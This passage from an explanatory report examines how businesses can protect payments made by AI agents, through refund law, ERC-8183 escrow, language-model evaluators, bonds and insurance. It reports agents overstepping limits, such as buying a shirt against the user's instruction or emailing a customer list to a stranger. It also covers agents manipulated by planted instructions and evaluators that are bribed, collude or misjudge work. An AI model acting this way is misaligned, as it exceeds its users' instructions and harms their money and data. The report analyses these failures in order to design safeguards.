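| Stablecoin transfer | Normally nobody | The token's issuer may freeze the money, but a freeze does not return it |

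A payer can therefore still get a refund after a final transfer if the law makes their bank bear the loss. In the United States, this duty also covers payment companies that hold a consumer's account, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A blockchain wallet whose owner alone holds the key may have no such company to provide a refund.

### Purchases the user did not want

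Fortune's August 2026 article on AP2 gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop records an order from the user's account, the payment service records a charge, and the agent provider records the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a standing permission that the user granted weeks earlier.

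A signed mandate could help this user, because if the shop required one for every purchase, the agent could not have bought the shirt without it. But if the user had signed a mandate for one shirt under $30, the agent could still have bought an ugly shirt. The merchant could use the signature to defeat a claim of fraud, and the shirt arrived as described, so the user would have lost the usual grounds for a chargeback. A broader mandate makes more bad purchases hard to dispute.

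US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the usual limits as $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards, if the consumer gives the bank adequate notice. But according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a consumer who gives an agent payment credentials has authorised its transfers from a bank account, even those that exceed its instructions. The bank may still be liable if it broke its own security procedures, or if the consumer had told the bank that the agent was no longer authorised. A user who revokes an agent's authority should therefore notify the bank as well as the agent's provider.

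Goodwin, a law firm, considers this question largely settled between users and banks, and sees more risk in disputes between users and the platforms that run the agents. But CBA, the trade association for US consumer banks, finds that existing protections have "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may end up bearing the cost of agents' mistakes, because the rules on bank errors cover incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. When Congress passed the underlying act in 1978, it had in mind people who might lend someone a card. It is less clear whether a user has handed over credentials when a wallet, such as OpenAI's, lets the agent pay without seeing the card details.

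The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's and the payment service's records.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive still governs refunds. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the payer may have to cover up to €50 if they lost their card, and more if they were grossly negligent. A signed mandate would be strong evidence of consent. Payers can also sometimes get a refund if they approved a payment without knowing the exact amount and the seller charged more than they could reasonably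 expect. This will seldom help a user whose agent stayed below a signed limit.

European consumers have a more useful right against the seller, which lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The user could therefore return the shirt and would usually lose only the postage. The United States has no general federal equivalent for online purchases. The European right has exceptions, including goods made to order and hotel bookings for fixed dates, so it would not help with Wagman's ruined holiday.

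The European Commission proposed rules specifically for agents on November 11, 2026. According to Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers consumer contracts that AI agents enter into. It would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but the European Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. Visa's rules of October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for purchases by agents.

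Most of these protections are for consumers. The garden firm is a business, so its rights depend largely on its contracts with its bank and suppliers and on the card network's rules. For a first purchase from an unknown seller, the firm should have the agent pay by card and choose returnable goods.

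## Holding payment in escrow until the work is checked

Escrow holds the garden firm's $300 fee until someone has checked the work, whereas a chargeback tries to recover money the seller already has.

### The basic sequence

1. The firm and the seller agree on the job, the price, the deadline and the test that the work has to pass.
2. The purchasing agent pays $300 into escrow.
3. The data-cleaning agent delivers the cleaned file.
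4. An evaluator compares the file with the agreed test.
5. The escrow pays the seller if the file passes, and refunds the firm if it fails.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) turns this sequence into a draft standard for smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. When the client creates a job, it names one evaluator, which can be a person, an agent, another smart contract or the client itself. The client cannot withdraw its payment before the deadline. After the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it, and neither side can appeal. Virtuals Protocol, an agent marketplace that helped write the standard, already runs a similar escrow. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), every job there settles through a single contract, which deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator before paying the provider.

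The parties also have to decide what happens if the evaluator never answers. Under ERC-8183, anyone can trigger a refund to the client once the deadline has passed, even if the provider submitted the work on time. A client that acts as its own evaluator can therefore get free work by doing nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose instead that silence count as acceptance. This protects the provider, but the client pays for bad work if it doesn't check before the review period ends. The garden firm should accept this rule only if its software will reliably check the file in time.

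The agreed test should be impossible to pass before delivery. *BazaarBench* (2026), a benchmark of marketplaces run by language-model agents, gives the example of a seller who asks the buyer to confirm a transaction before the scheduled delivery. A buyer's agent trying to be helpful might agree, which would release the escrow payment for goods the seller had not sent.

### Paying by milestone

Suppose the firm wants ten mailing lists cleaned for $1,000. It could pay in advance, hold the whole fee in escrow until the end, or split the job into ten $100 milestones and start each one only after an evaluator has approved the one before. The table assumes that each check costs $8 and that the evaluator misjudges one in ten good deliveries and one in ten bad ones.

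| | Paid in advance | One escrow payment | Ten milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the firm can lose before the next check | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Most unpaid work the seller can have done | $0 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Cost of checking the whole job | $0 | $8 | $80 |
| Firm's average loss if all the work is bad | $1,000 | $100 | $11 |
| Chance of at least one wrong rejection if all the work is good | 0% | 10% | 65% |

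The $11 figure assumes that the firm stops at the first rejection and that the evaluator's mistakes are independent. An evaluator that always overlooks one kind of error could approve all ten lists, and the firm would lose the full $1,000. The 65% figure is a reason to let the seller correct and resubmit rejected work.

The cost of checking depends on how the evaluator charges. If the fee is 5% of the payment, ten checks would cost $50 in total, the same as one check of the whole job. But on the standard's discussion page, also titled *ERC-8183* (2026), the operator of one evaluation service reports replacing its proportional fee with a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs. With a fixed fee, each extra milestone adds to the total cost. ERC-8183 has no milestones, so the firm would have to create ten separate jobs.

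Milestones work best if each part is useful by itself. Six clean mailing lists are worth having, but if a seller abandons a database migration after six of ten stages, the firm may have paid $600 for nothing. A seller can also do the easy parts first and then leave. The firm can reduce this risk by scheduling the hardest part early or keeping a larger payment for the end.

### Proof that the agent did the work

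*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes releasing the money only after software has verified a "proof of task execution". The proof includes cryptographic receipts of what the agent sent to other services and what came back. It can also include a statement from the computer's hardware that the agent ran in a protected environment. If the proof fails or time runs out, the client gets a refund.

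The amount of proof depends on the value of the transaction:

- For payments under $10, the system may accept a simple receipt, and it settles many payments together.
- From $10 to $1,000, each payment has its own escrow account and needs the full proof.
- Above $1,000, the system requires several independent witnesses or additional hardware evidence, and it waits longer before treating the payment as final.

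This keeps the cost of checking in proportion to the stakes, but the firm should apply the tiers to the job's total price. Otherwise, a seller could split a $90 job into ten $9 payments and avoid the full proof.

TessPay's evidence could show that the data-cleaning agent queried an address service and received certain answers, but not that the agent put the right address in the right row. Goenka and colleagues leave output quality to future work and report no experiment.

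### Jobs that need money first

The $200 for address look-ups is harder to protect than the fee. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of payment and compensation rules that distinguishes fee-only jobs from fund-involving ones. In a fee-only job, such as making a slide deck, the client risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. In a fund-involving job, such as a currency trade, the client must also hand over money before anyone can check the result.

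Escrow alone fails when the delegate needs the client's money to do the job, because the delegate cannot use money that is locked up, and escrow no longer protects the money once the delegate has it. Crapis and colleagues describe an optional extension for token exchanges that has this weakness. The contract holds the fee but forwards the client's capital to the provider at the start. The provider must deposit the exchanged tokens before it can submit the work. If it never deposits them, the client gets back the fee but not the capital. If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract returns the deposited tokens to the provider and again refunds only the fee to the client.

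ARS adds an underwriter, a party that accepts the risk in return for a premium and may require the provider to post collateral. Hua and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Andy, whose assistant agent hires a provider to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant requests the exchange and offers a $0.50 fee.
2. The provider asks for $2 and the assistant accepts. Both sign the agreement, and every later message refers to that signed version, so neither side can substitute other terms.
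3. The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow.
4. The provider asks the underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees, for a premium of $0.20 from Andy and $1 of collateral from the provider.
5. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the collateral.
6. The assistant approves the release of the $10. Either Andy or the underwriter must also approve it.
7. The provider receives the $10, exchanges it through a bank and submits the bank's receipt.
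8. The evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement, and the system settles the fee, the collateral and any claim.

If the policy covers the full $10, the two extreme outcomes are as follows:

| | The exchange succeeds | The provider loses all $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Andy | Receives the Canadian dollars and pays $2.20 in fee and premium | Recovers the $10 and the $2 fee, and loses the $0.20 premium |
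| Provider | Earns $2 and recovers its $1 | Earns nothing and loses its $1 |
| Underwriter | Earns $0.20 | Pays $9 beyond the collateral, for a net loss of $8.80 |

Andy can still go ahead if the underwriter refuses, he declines the premium, or the provider won't post collateral, but he must explicitly accept the whole risk. Otherwise the job ends and the provider gets back any collateral it posted.

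Collateral of $1 would hardly deter a provider that could steal $10, so Andy's protection depends mainly on the underwriter's ability to pay. The underwriter breaks even on these terms if about 2.2% of such jobs end in a total loss, since 0.022 × $9 is about $0.20. The average failure rate in Hua and colleagues' simulation was 15%, and at that rate the underwriter would have to charge a premium of $1.35 to break even.

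### The ARS simulation

The simulation covered 5,000 jobs involving funds, with a median of about $55 at stake. The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs and set the premium at its expected loss after collateral, plus a margin. Each client estimated the provider's failure rate from an imperfect memory of 100 past transactions, and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers posted collateral 90% of the time when the amount was negligible, but only 10% when it equalled the whole sum at stake. If the provider refused, the client went ahead without cover half the time and cancelled the job otherwise.

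When the premium included no margin and risk estimates were accurate, clients chose cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished with a deficit of $1,412. When the premium was doubled, clients chose cover for 13% of jobs and their losses fell by only 24%. The underwriter did best with a 60% margin, finishing with $9,431. Across these settings, failures also fell by 12% to 23%, because collateral demands stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

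Inaccurate estimates cost the underwriter much more. When it missed all of the risk, it charged nothing for cover. Clients then chose cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483.

The reductions in clients' losses overstate the benefit to clients because they leave out the premiums. With no margin, premiums on covered jobs should on average equal the underwriter's payouts, so only the part that comes from collateral is a net gain to clients. The $1,412 deficit must therefore be bad luck in a single run, though it is still a reason for an underwriter to hold reserves. The fall in failures depends on the assumed rates at which providers refuse and clients cancel, and cancellations also stop jobs that would have succeeded. Hua and colleagues did not try to match real failure rates, and they consider estimating risk harder than settling payments. They also assumed that the true outcome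 of every job is discovered, so the simulation does not test what happens when the evaluator is wrong.

The garden firm has cheaper ways to protect its $200. Its purchasing agent could buy the address look-ups itself and pass the results to the seller, which would make the work a fee-only job. If the seller has to make the purchases, the firm could release $20 at a time and ask for receipts before each new release, which would cut the entrusted funds at risk from $200 to $20. ARS would not help with the customer list, because it models only losses of money.

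### When the evaluator is the weak point

An escrow acts on a verdict that somebody else has to supply, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) point out in *RAILS*, a proposal for settling agents' transactions. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), tested how much this matters. They ran the ERC-8183 contract on a local blockchain, using tasks whose results software could check exactly, and compared three ways to release the payment:

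| Who can release the payment | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, as it chooses | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, if an automatic test passes | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The provider as well, if the same test passes | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic test stopped payments for bad work, but an evaluator could still leave good work unpaid by not responding. Letting the provider start the test solved that problem. Sun and colleagues scripted the evaluator's misconduct, so the results show which failures each arrangement allows but not how often real evaluators misbehave.

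The contract worked correctly in every case, so a buyer who checks only that an escrow's code is sound learns little about whether it will pay for the right work.

#### Wrong verdicts

An honest evaluator can also be wrong, especially about quality. Sun and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge the same 120 answers to users' requests. Human raters had found 48 of the answers good enough and 72 not. The results for four models from the Qwen family, with the smallest first, show a trade-off:

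| Model | Bad answers approved, out of 72 | Good answers not approved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The stricter models protected the client better but would have left honest providers unpaid more often. Stronger models would probably do better, and helpfulness ratings are less clear-cut than a well-written contract. Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 answers, mostly because it reached its output limit before deciding. Under ERC-8183, each of those jobs would have ended in a refund, however good the work was.

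An evaluator that runs on the same model as the worker may miss the same mistakes, as with the paired copies that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan add that language models used as judges tend to favour their own output and longer answers.

#### Bribes and bad incentives

A provider can bribe an evaluator or secretly run the evaluator itself. It can also register many evaluators under false names, so that a client is likely to pick one of them. A separate survey, also called *SoK* (2026), lists all three attacks. Sun and colleagues reason that an evaluator with no bond risks only its future earnings. If it expects ten more jobs at $15 each, a bribe of $150 is enough, even if the escrow holds $10,000. Bribing a new evaluator that expects no future jobs may cost almost nothing.

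Fees can bias an evaluator even without a bribe. The sample code for ERC-8183 pays the evaluator only when it approves the work. With a 5% fee, the evaluator of the $300 data-cleaning job would earn $15 for approving it and nothing for rejecting it. The simple remedy is to pay the same fee for either verdict. Penalties can create the opposite bias, because an evaluator that loses money only for wrong approvals has a reason to reject anything doubtful.

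#### Objective tests

An automatic test is the best defence if the parties can write one, since nobody can bribe it and either side can run it. For the data-cleaning job, the software could confirm that every postcode exists and that no customer's record is missing. But an agent could pass both tests by replacing each bad address with any valid one. For a better test, the firm could take 59 records whose correct addresses it knows, damage them, and mix them in with the rest. If the agent cannot recognise them and repairs all 59, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 5% of similar records wrong.

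Automatic tests can also reject good work for trivial reasons. Sun and colleagues had eight models compute digital fingerprints of documents. All 64 results were correct, but nine did not follow the required format. The parties should try the test on a sample before any money depends on it.

#### Several evaluators

Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. When Sun and colleagues required both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B to approve an answer, the number of bad answers approved fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma never rejected a bad answer that Qwen had approved, and the drop came from two cases where Gemma gave no usable verdict. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, and requiring all three to agree reduced the number to 13 but left more good answers unapproved. When two votes out of three were enough, 34 bad answers were approved, twice as many as with Qwen and Gemma alone.

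Adding members to a committee of evaluators cannot fully make up for mistakes they share. Suppose each evaluator is wrong with probability *e*, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is *ρ*. Sun and colleagues prove that some such committees are wrong at least *ρe* of the time, however many members they have. One example is a committee in which all the members copy one shared opinion with probability *ρ* and otherwise judge independently. If *e* is 20% and *ρ* is 0.5, this committee is wrong at least 10% of the time.

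Choosing evaluators at random makes collusion harder. A developer on the *ERC-8183* discussion page proposes random selection weighted by the money each evaluator has staked, so that clients cannot choose a friendly one. A provider could still bribe the evaluator after the selection, and a wealthy attacker could stake enough to be chosen often. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* describes a blockchain that can restrict the evaluator role to verified humans. This makes it harder to create thousands of fake evaluators, but a verified human could still take a bribe.

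#### Arbitration

An arbitrator can consider evidence that an automatic test leaves out. Reid and colleagues recommend naming the arbitrators and the standard of evidence in the contract, but they warn that this process works only at human speed. Arbitration is also expensive for small jobs. Two hours of an arbitrator's time at $50 an hour would cost a third of the fee in the data-cleaning dispute.

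De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan would combine automatic tests, language-model judges and human arbitrators to check the work. Each would have to state the evidence behind its verdict, and the contract would set a minimum standard of evidence for releasing money. Payment would become final only after an appeal period. The standard could be set high enough that a seller's own claim to have finished would not release the money, but an evaluator could still misread good evidence.

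Arbitrators also disagree about matters of taste, such as whether an advertisement is persuasive. For that kind of work, the garden firm could agree to pay $30 for a sample whether or not the employee who judges it likes it. The seller then has no reason to dispute the employee's opinion, and the firm risks only $30 before deciding whether to order the rest.

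## Requiring a bond or insurance

A bond can cover losses that escrow cannot, such as damage to the garden firm's records and the $200 for look-ups, because the seller deposits its own money before starting.

### Compensation and deterrence

A bond has two purposes, to compensate the firm and to deter the seller from cheating, and they can call for very different amounts.

Suppose the firm needs the cleaned list for a spring mailing that usually earns it $1,500. If the seller keeps the $200 and delivers nothing, the seller gains $200 but the firm loses $1,700. A $300 bond would make the theft unprofitable if the firm were certain to catch it, but would repay less than a fifth of the firm's loss. A bond can also be large enough to cover the loss but too small to deter theft. If the firm would lose only the $200, a $200 bond covers the full loss, but theft is still profitable on average if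 the firm catches only half of such thefts.

Slashing does not always compensate anyone. Ethereum, for example, destroys most of the money it takes from operators who break the rules for maintaining its ledger. The firm should therefore check who receives a forfeited bond.

Construction has long used performance bonds to provide both compensation and deterrence. Hua and colleagues list them in a comparison of how industries protect their clients, with an insurer or other surety bearing the remaining risk. The surety promises to pay the client, or arrange for someone to finish the building, if the contractor fails. It can then try to recover its costs from the contractor, who therefore still has a reason to do the job properly. The contractor pays a fee for this promise and usually doesn't have to lock up the full amount.

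Most bonds in smart contracts have no surety. The seller locks its own money in the contract, where it remains even if the seller disappears, but the seller can't use that money for anything else. There is also no surety to find another company to clean the database if the seller doesn't.

### What Bonded Recourse fixes in advance

The bonding system that Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, called Recourse, covers actions whose harm has a known limit. Before an agent acts, a contract fixes:

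- the permitted action and the data or systems it may affect
- the method of repair
- the kinds of loss it covers
- the payout formula and its cap
- the size of the bond
- the evidence for a claim, and who must sign it
- the deadlines for repairs, claims and challenges

The software blocks the action if these terms are too vague to check or the repair method is unavailable. It also blocks the action if the bond cannot cover the largest possible payout plus any claims already open.

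Suppose the seller's agent is allowed to delete duplicates from the firm's address table. The contract pays $5 for each genuine record the firm permanently loses and $1 for each minute the table is unavailable, up to $500. The agent deletes 400 genuine records by mistake.

1. Software records which rows the agent deleted and signs a receipt.
2. The repair tool restores 380 rows from a snapshot in 60 minutes. The other 20 were newer than the snapshot. A second receipt records this.
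3. The firm claims 20 × $5 + 60 × $1 = $160.
4. If nobody challenges the claim in time, the contract pays $160 from the bond.

If payment came before repair, the firm could claim $2,000 for the 400 rows and would receive the full $500, mostly for records it could recover. Repairing first also shows how much loss remains, so an arbitrator doesn't have to judge someone's estimate of it.

Recourse handles a failed action in one of three ways:

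| Situation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The contract covers the loss, the repair has run, and reliable receipts determine the sum | Automatic payment unless somebody challenges |
| The contract covers the loss, but evidence is missing, the repair failed, or the sum needs judgement | Arbitration, up to the cap |
| The loss is outside the contract, such as leaked data or knock-on losses with no limit | No payout |

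Automatic payment requires evidence that the seller can't forge. The database host could sign the receipt, for example, or the change could be on a public ledger that anyone can check. If only the seller's software signed the receipt, the claim goes to arbitration. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse with a local database, a code repository and a store of cloud settings. The operator's own software signed every receipt, so none would have qualified for automatic payment under their rules. They leave receipts signed by real hosting companies to future work.

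### Who checks the claims

A client can also cheat by claiming for records it never lost. Recourse therefore requires a deposit with each automatic claim and lets others challenge the claim by posting their own deposit. The challenger wins the claimant's deposit if it is right and loses its own if it is wrong.

Let *b* be the claimant's deposit, *g* the challenger's deposit as a share of *b*, and *c* the cost of checking. If the claim is false with probability *p*, a challenger can expect to gain

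*pb* − (1 − *p*)*gb* − *c*.

This is positive only if *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = (*g* + *c*/*b*) / (1 + *g*).

With deposits of $100 each and a checking cost of $10, *p*\* is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. A challenger needs to be at least 55% sure that the claim is false.

| Claimant's deposit | Challenger's deposit | Cost of checking | Threshold *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 | 0.505 |
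| $100 | $100 | $10 | 0.55 |
| $100 | $50 | $10 | 0.40 |
| $20 | $20 | $10 | 0.75 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | 1.00 |

Small deposits leave claims unprotected. In the last row, even a challenger who is certain of being right only breaks even. Reducing the challenger's deposit lowers how sure a challenger must be to break even, but it also makes it cheaper to delay honest claims with groundless challenges.

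The formula also ignores the fact that people usually have to check a claim before they know whether it is false. If checking costs $10 and a successful challenge wins $100, an outsider profits from routine checking only if more than one claim in ten is false. Discouraging false claims therefore also weakens the incentive to look for them.

The seller has a stronger reason to check, because any false claim that succeeds is paid from its bond. With $100 deposits and a $500 payout at stake, it should challenge a claim if it thinks the chance that the claim is false is more than about 16%. But challenging claims protects the bond only while the seller is watching for them.

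Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated what happens when claimants inflate their losses and nobody challenges them. The loss rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853. In another run, colluding challengers got 58% of claims wrongly rejected. The researchers scripted this behaviour, so the figures show how badly the system can fail but not how often it would. If the garden firm accepts such a bond, it should find out who is responsible for checking claims and who pays them.

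### How much harm the bond covered

The main test used a synthetic workload on a database, with one unit of harm for each deleted row:

| Protection | Harm done | Repaired | Paid out | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Repair only | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Centralized escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
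| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Compared with repair alone, Recourse cut uncompensated harm from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts account for 1,198 units of this reduction. The other 1,332 come from actions that Recourse refused to admit, so the harm never happened. Refusing the same actions without a bond would have reduced the figure to 3,668. The test does not count the value of the work that the refusals prevented.

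Centralized escrow, in which one platform holds the money, scored exactly the same as the blockchain version because both were tested with the same payout rule, cap and faults. The blockchain itself did not reduce losses in this test. Its advantage is that no platform can keep the bond, block a challenge or erase the record of a claim. If the firm and the seller both trust a marketplace, ordinary escrow is simpler.

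The cost of using a blockchain is uncertain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling an undisputed claim on Base would cost $278, or 28% of a $1,000 cap. But their estimate assumes a transaction price more than 4,000 times the one they measured on Base's test network, where prices may be unrealistically low.

#### Choosing the size of the bond

When claims arrived one at a time, raising the bond above the cap on a single payout gave no improvement, because the cap limited each payout. A bond equal to the cap left 4,760 units uncompensated, compared with 6,260 for a bond of half the cap. As bond size increased across the range tested, the share of the bond in use fell from 67% to 3%.

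A bond of ten times the payout cap covered bursts of up to eight simultaneous failures, but a burst of 16 left a shortfall of 2,983 units. The bond should therefore be at least the payout cap multiplied by the number of claims that could be open at once.

If a seller's agents all run on one model, a single fault may harm nearly all of its clients at once. Suppose the seller has 30 clients, a $500 cap for each and a shared bond of $5,000. If a faulty update damages every client's database on the same day, valid claims could total $15,000, but the bond, divided equally, would pay each client only about $167. A firm hiring the seller should ask how many other clients the bond protects, or insist on a separate bond.

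### Paying for broken promises

Some bonds pay a fixed sum whenever an agent breaks a rule, which avoids the work of measuring the loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system. Despite the title, it works like a bond, because the agent's provider deposits the money.

The provider makes a promise that software can check, for example that an agent will email only people on a certain list. The system records the agent's actions and puts digital fingerprints of the records on a blockchain, so that nobody can change the records unnoticed. A client who suspects a violation posts a deposit and files a claim. The provider then has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. If the provider doesn't, or if the records don't match the fingerprints, the client wins.

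A bond or insurance would compensate clients for losses that standard contracts often don't cover. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A firm that pays $100 a month could therefore normally recover no more than $1,200.

In records from three benchmarks, the checks detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agents also kept structured records of matters such as the user's consent. In runs with no violation, the false-alarm rate was about 7%.

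The overall figure is probably too optimistic. More than half of the violations came from a benchmark of planted instructions, where the researchers wrote promises that fitted the attacks. One promise barred the agent from sending a particular phishing link, which a real provider would not know about in advance. In a benchmark of customer-service work, the checks detected violations in only 18% of the runs that had them, or 60% with the better records. At those rates, a seller would often keep its bond after breaking a promise.

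Fixed payouts can also reward people for causing violations. If the firm loses $40 when the agent breaks a promise but collects $250, it gains by tricking the agent into breaking one. A provider that knows how to trigger a violation can do so in its own sessions and collect its whole reserve before any real client files a claim.

### An insurer that posts the bond

A seller without much money could pay somebody else to post the bond. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that specialised insurers do this for a premium:

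1. The insurer examines the seller's agent and locks up a stake behind it. The seller pays the premium and may add a smaller deposit of its own, called a deductible, which the insurer can take if the agent misbehaves.
2. The seller shows the garden firm proof of cover.
3. If something goes wrong, the firm files a claim with evidence and a small deposit. The insurer pays or refuses.
4. If the insurer refuses, the firm can escalate. Both sides post further deposits and a verifier decides. The losing side forfeits its deposit and pays the verifier's fee.

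In return for cover, the seller lets the insurer read the agent's private logs, so the insurer can investigate a claim without making the logs public. Different insurers could specialise in different risks, such as manipulated instructions or faulty payments, and another insurer could rely on their checks when it posts the main stake.

The insurer's money provides the compensation, but only the seller's own potential losses deter it from cheating. Hu and Chen therefore set separate conditions:

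- For compensation, the insurer's stake must be at least as large as the client's loss.
- For deterrence, the seller's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed its gain from cheating.

In the spring-mailing example, an insurer's stake of $1,700 would cover the firm's whole loss. But if the seller had only a $50 deductible and expected $100 of future profit, it would still gain by taking the $200. Raising the deductible above $100 would remove that gain, but raising the insurer's stake would not affect it.

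Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under these conditions if escalating a valid claim is also worth the cost. This means that nobody gains by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake, which is a strong assumption because the language models tested by Sun and colleagues often misjudged work. Hu and Chen did not test the design.

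### What insurers sold by late 2026

The insurance that companies could buy was more conventional. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to agents was in older cyber, professional and general liability policies that do not mention AI. This is called silent coverage because the policies neither clearly include nor clearly exclude the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which helps provide insurance for agents and would benefit from a larger market.

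Insurers have begun to exclude the risk explicitly. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the body that drafts standard US policy forms introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI, which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers filed exclusions of their own, and that US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms.

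Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written to cover security events, such as a break-in or a theft by an employee. If the garden firm's purchasing agent emails the customer list to a stranger from a mailbox it is allowed to use, that may not count as one. Most insurers were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, but some were discussing them for costly decisions by agents that had worked as designed.

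Several companies have sold insurance that explicitly covers AI. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained a policy backed by AIUC's safety standard. The policy launched in February 2026, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), and ElevenLabs describes it as the first such policy to cover AI voice agents. Trout and colleagues found separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million for failures such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement. They describe these policies as expensive, in short supply and often narrow in coverage.

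Small firms also had some choice of insurance. HSB, part of Munich Re, offered them cover against lawsuits over their use of AI, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. In November, Cowbell launched a standalone policy for small and midsize businesses. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that the policy addresses cases outside standard cyber and general liability cover.

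The garden firm should check whose losses a policy covers. Liability insurance pays when someone else has a claim against the policyholder. The firm's own liability policy could help if customers sue over leaked addresses, but normally not if the purchasing agent wastes $2,000 of the firm's money. The firm needs first-party cover for that. If the seller has liability insurance, the firm may be able to recover a loss the seller caused, but it should read the exclusions and check whether other clients' claims count towards the same limit.

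### Pricing without loss data

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims, but there are few such records for agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that no closed claim histories exist yet. Old claims would also be a poor guide to new models. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, says that agents leave thin records and do not behave the same way every time.

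Trout and colleagues would use tests in place of claims. The insurer would run trials on normal work to estimate how often an agent fails, and attack it deliberately to see how bad a failure could be. It would multiply likelihood, severity and amount of use, then adjust for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many clients failing together. It would repeat the tests often, perhaps every quarter, because both agents and attacks change.

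Xu and colleagues set the price of coverage by the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions, because the same model can do far more damage in one setting than another. In their simulation, when everyone was charged a single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. Their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But the researchers wrote the rules that determined the simulated losses, so this small error is not evidence that the method could predict real claims.

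Accurate premiums also do not prevent losses. In a separate test on 1,000 records of real coding agents, Xu and colleagues used the same risk signals to decide when to review or restrict an action. This reduced the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

Shared failures are harder to insure. Normally, an insurer with many customers can predict its total claims fairly well, because a few bad cases average out. Xu and colleagues show that this stops working if one faulty update can affect everyone. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim does not fall to zero but approaches

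*q*(1 − *q*)*D*²,

where *q* is the probability of a shared failure and *D* is how much it raises the average claim.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers whose claims average $10 each in a normal year. Once in a hundred years, on average, a faulty model raises the average claim to $1,000. The expected claim is then $19.90 per customer per year, so premiums set at that amount bring in $199,000 a year. The bad year costs $10 million, or about 50 years of premiums. Adding customers increases both figures in proportion, so a bad year would still cost about 50 years of premiums.

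Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, since three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use. This exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the garden firm without cover for one of the likelier causes of a large loss. It can also lead to disputes, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell a fault in the model from a mistake in the seller's setup.

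### Moral hazard

Insurance can make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. If the seller's insurer pays for every botched database, the seller has less reason to test its agent. The riskiest sellers also have the most reason to buy cover, a problem known as adverse selection.

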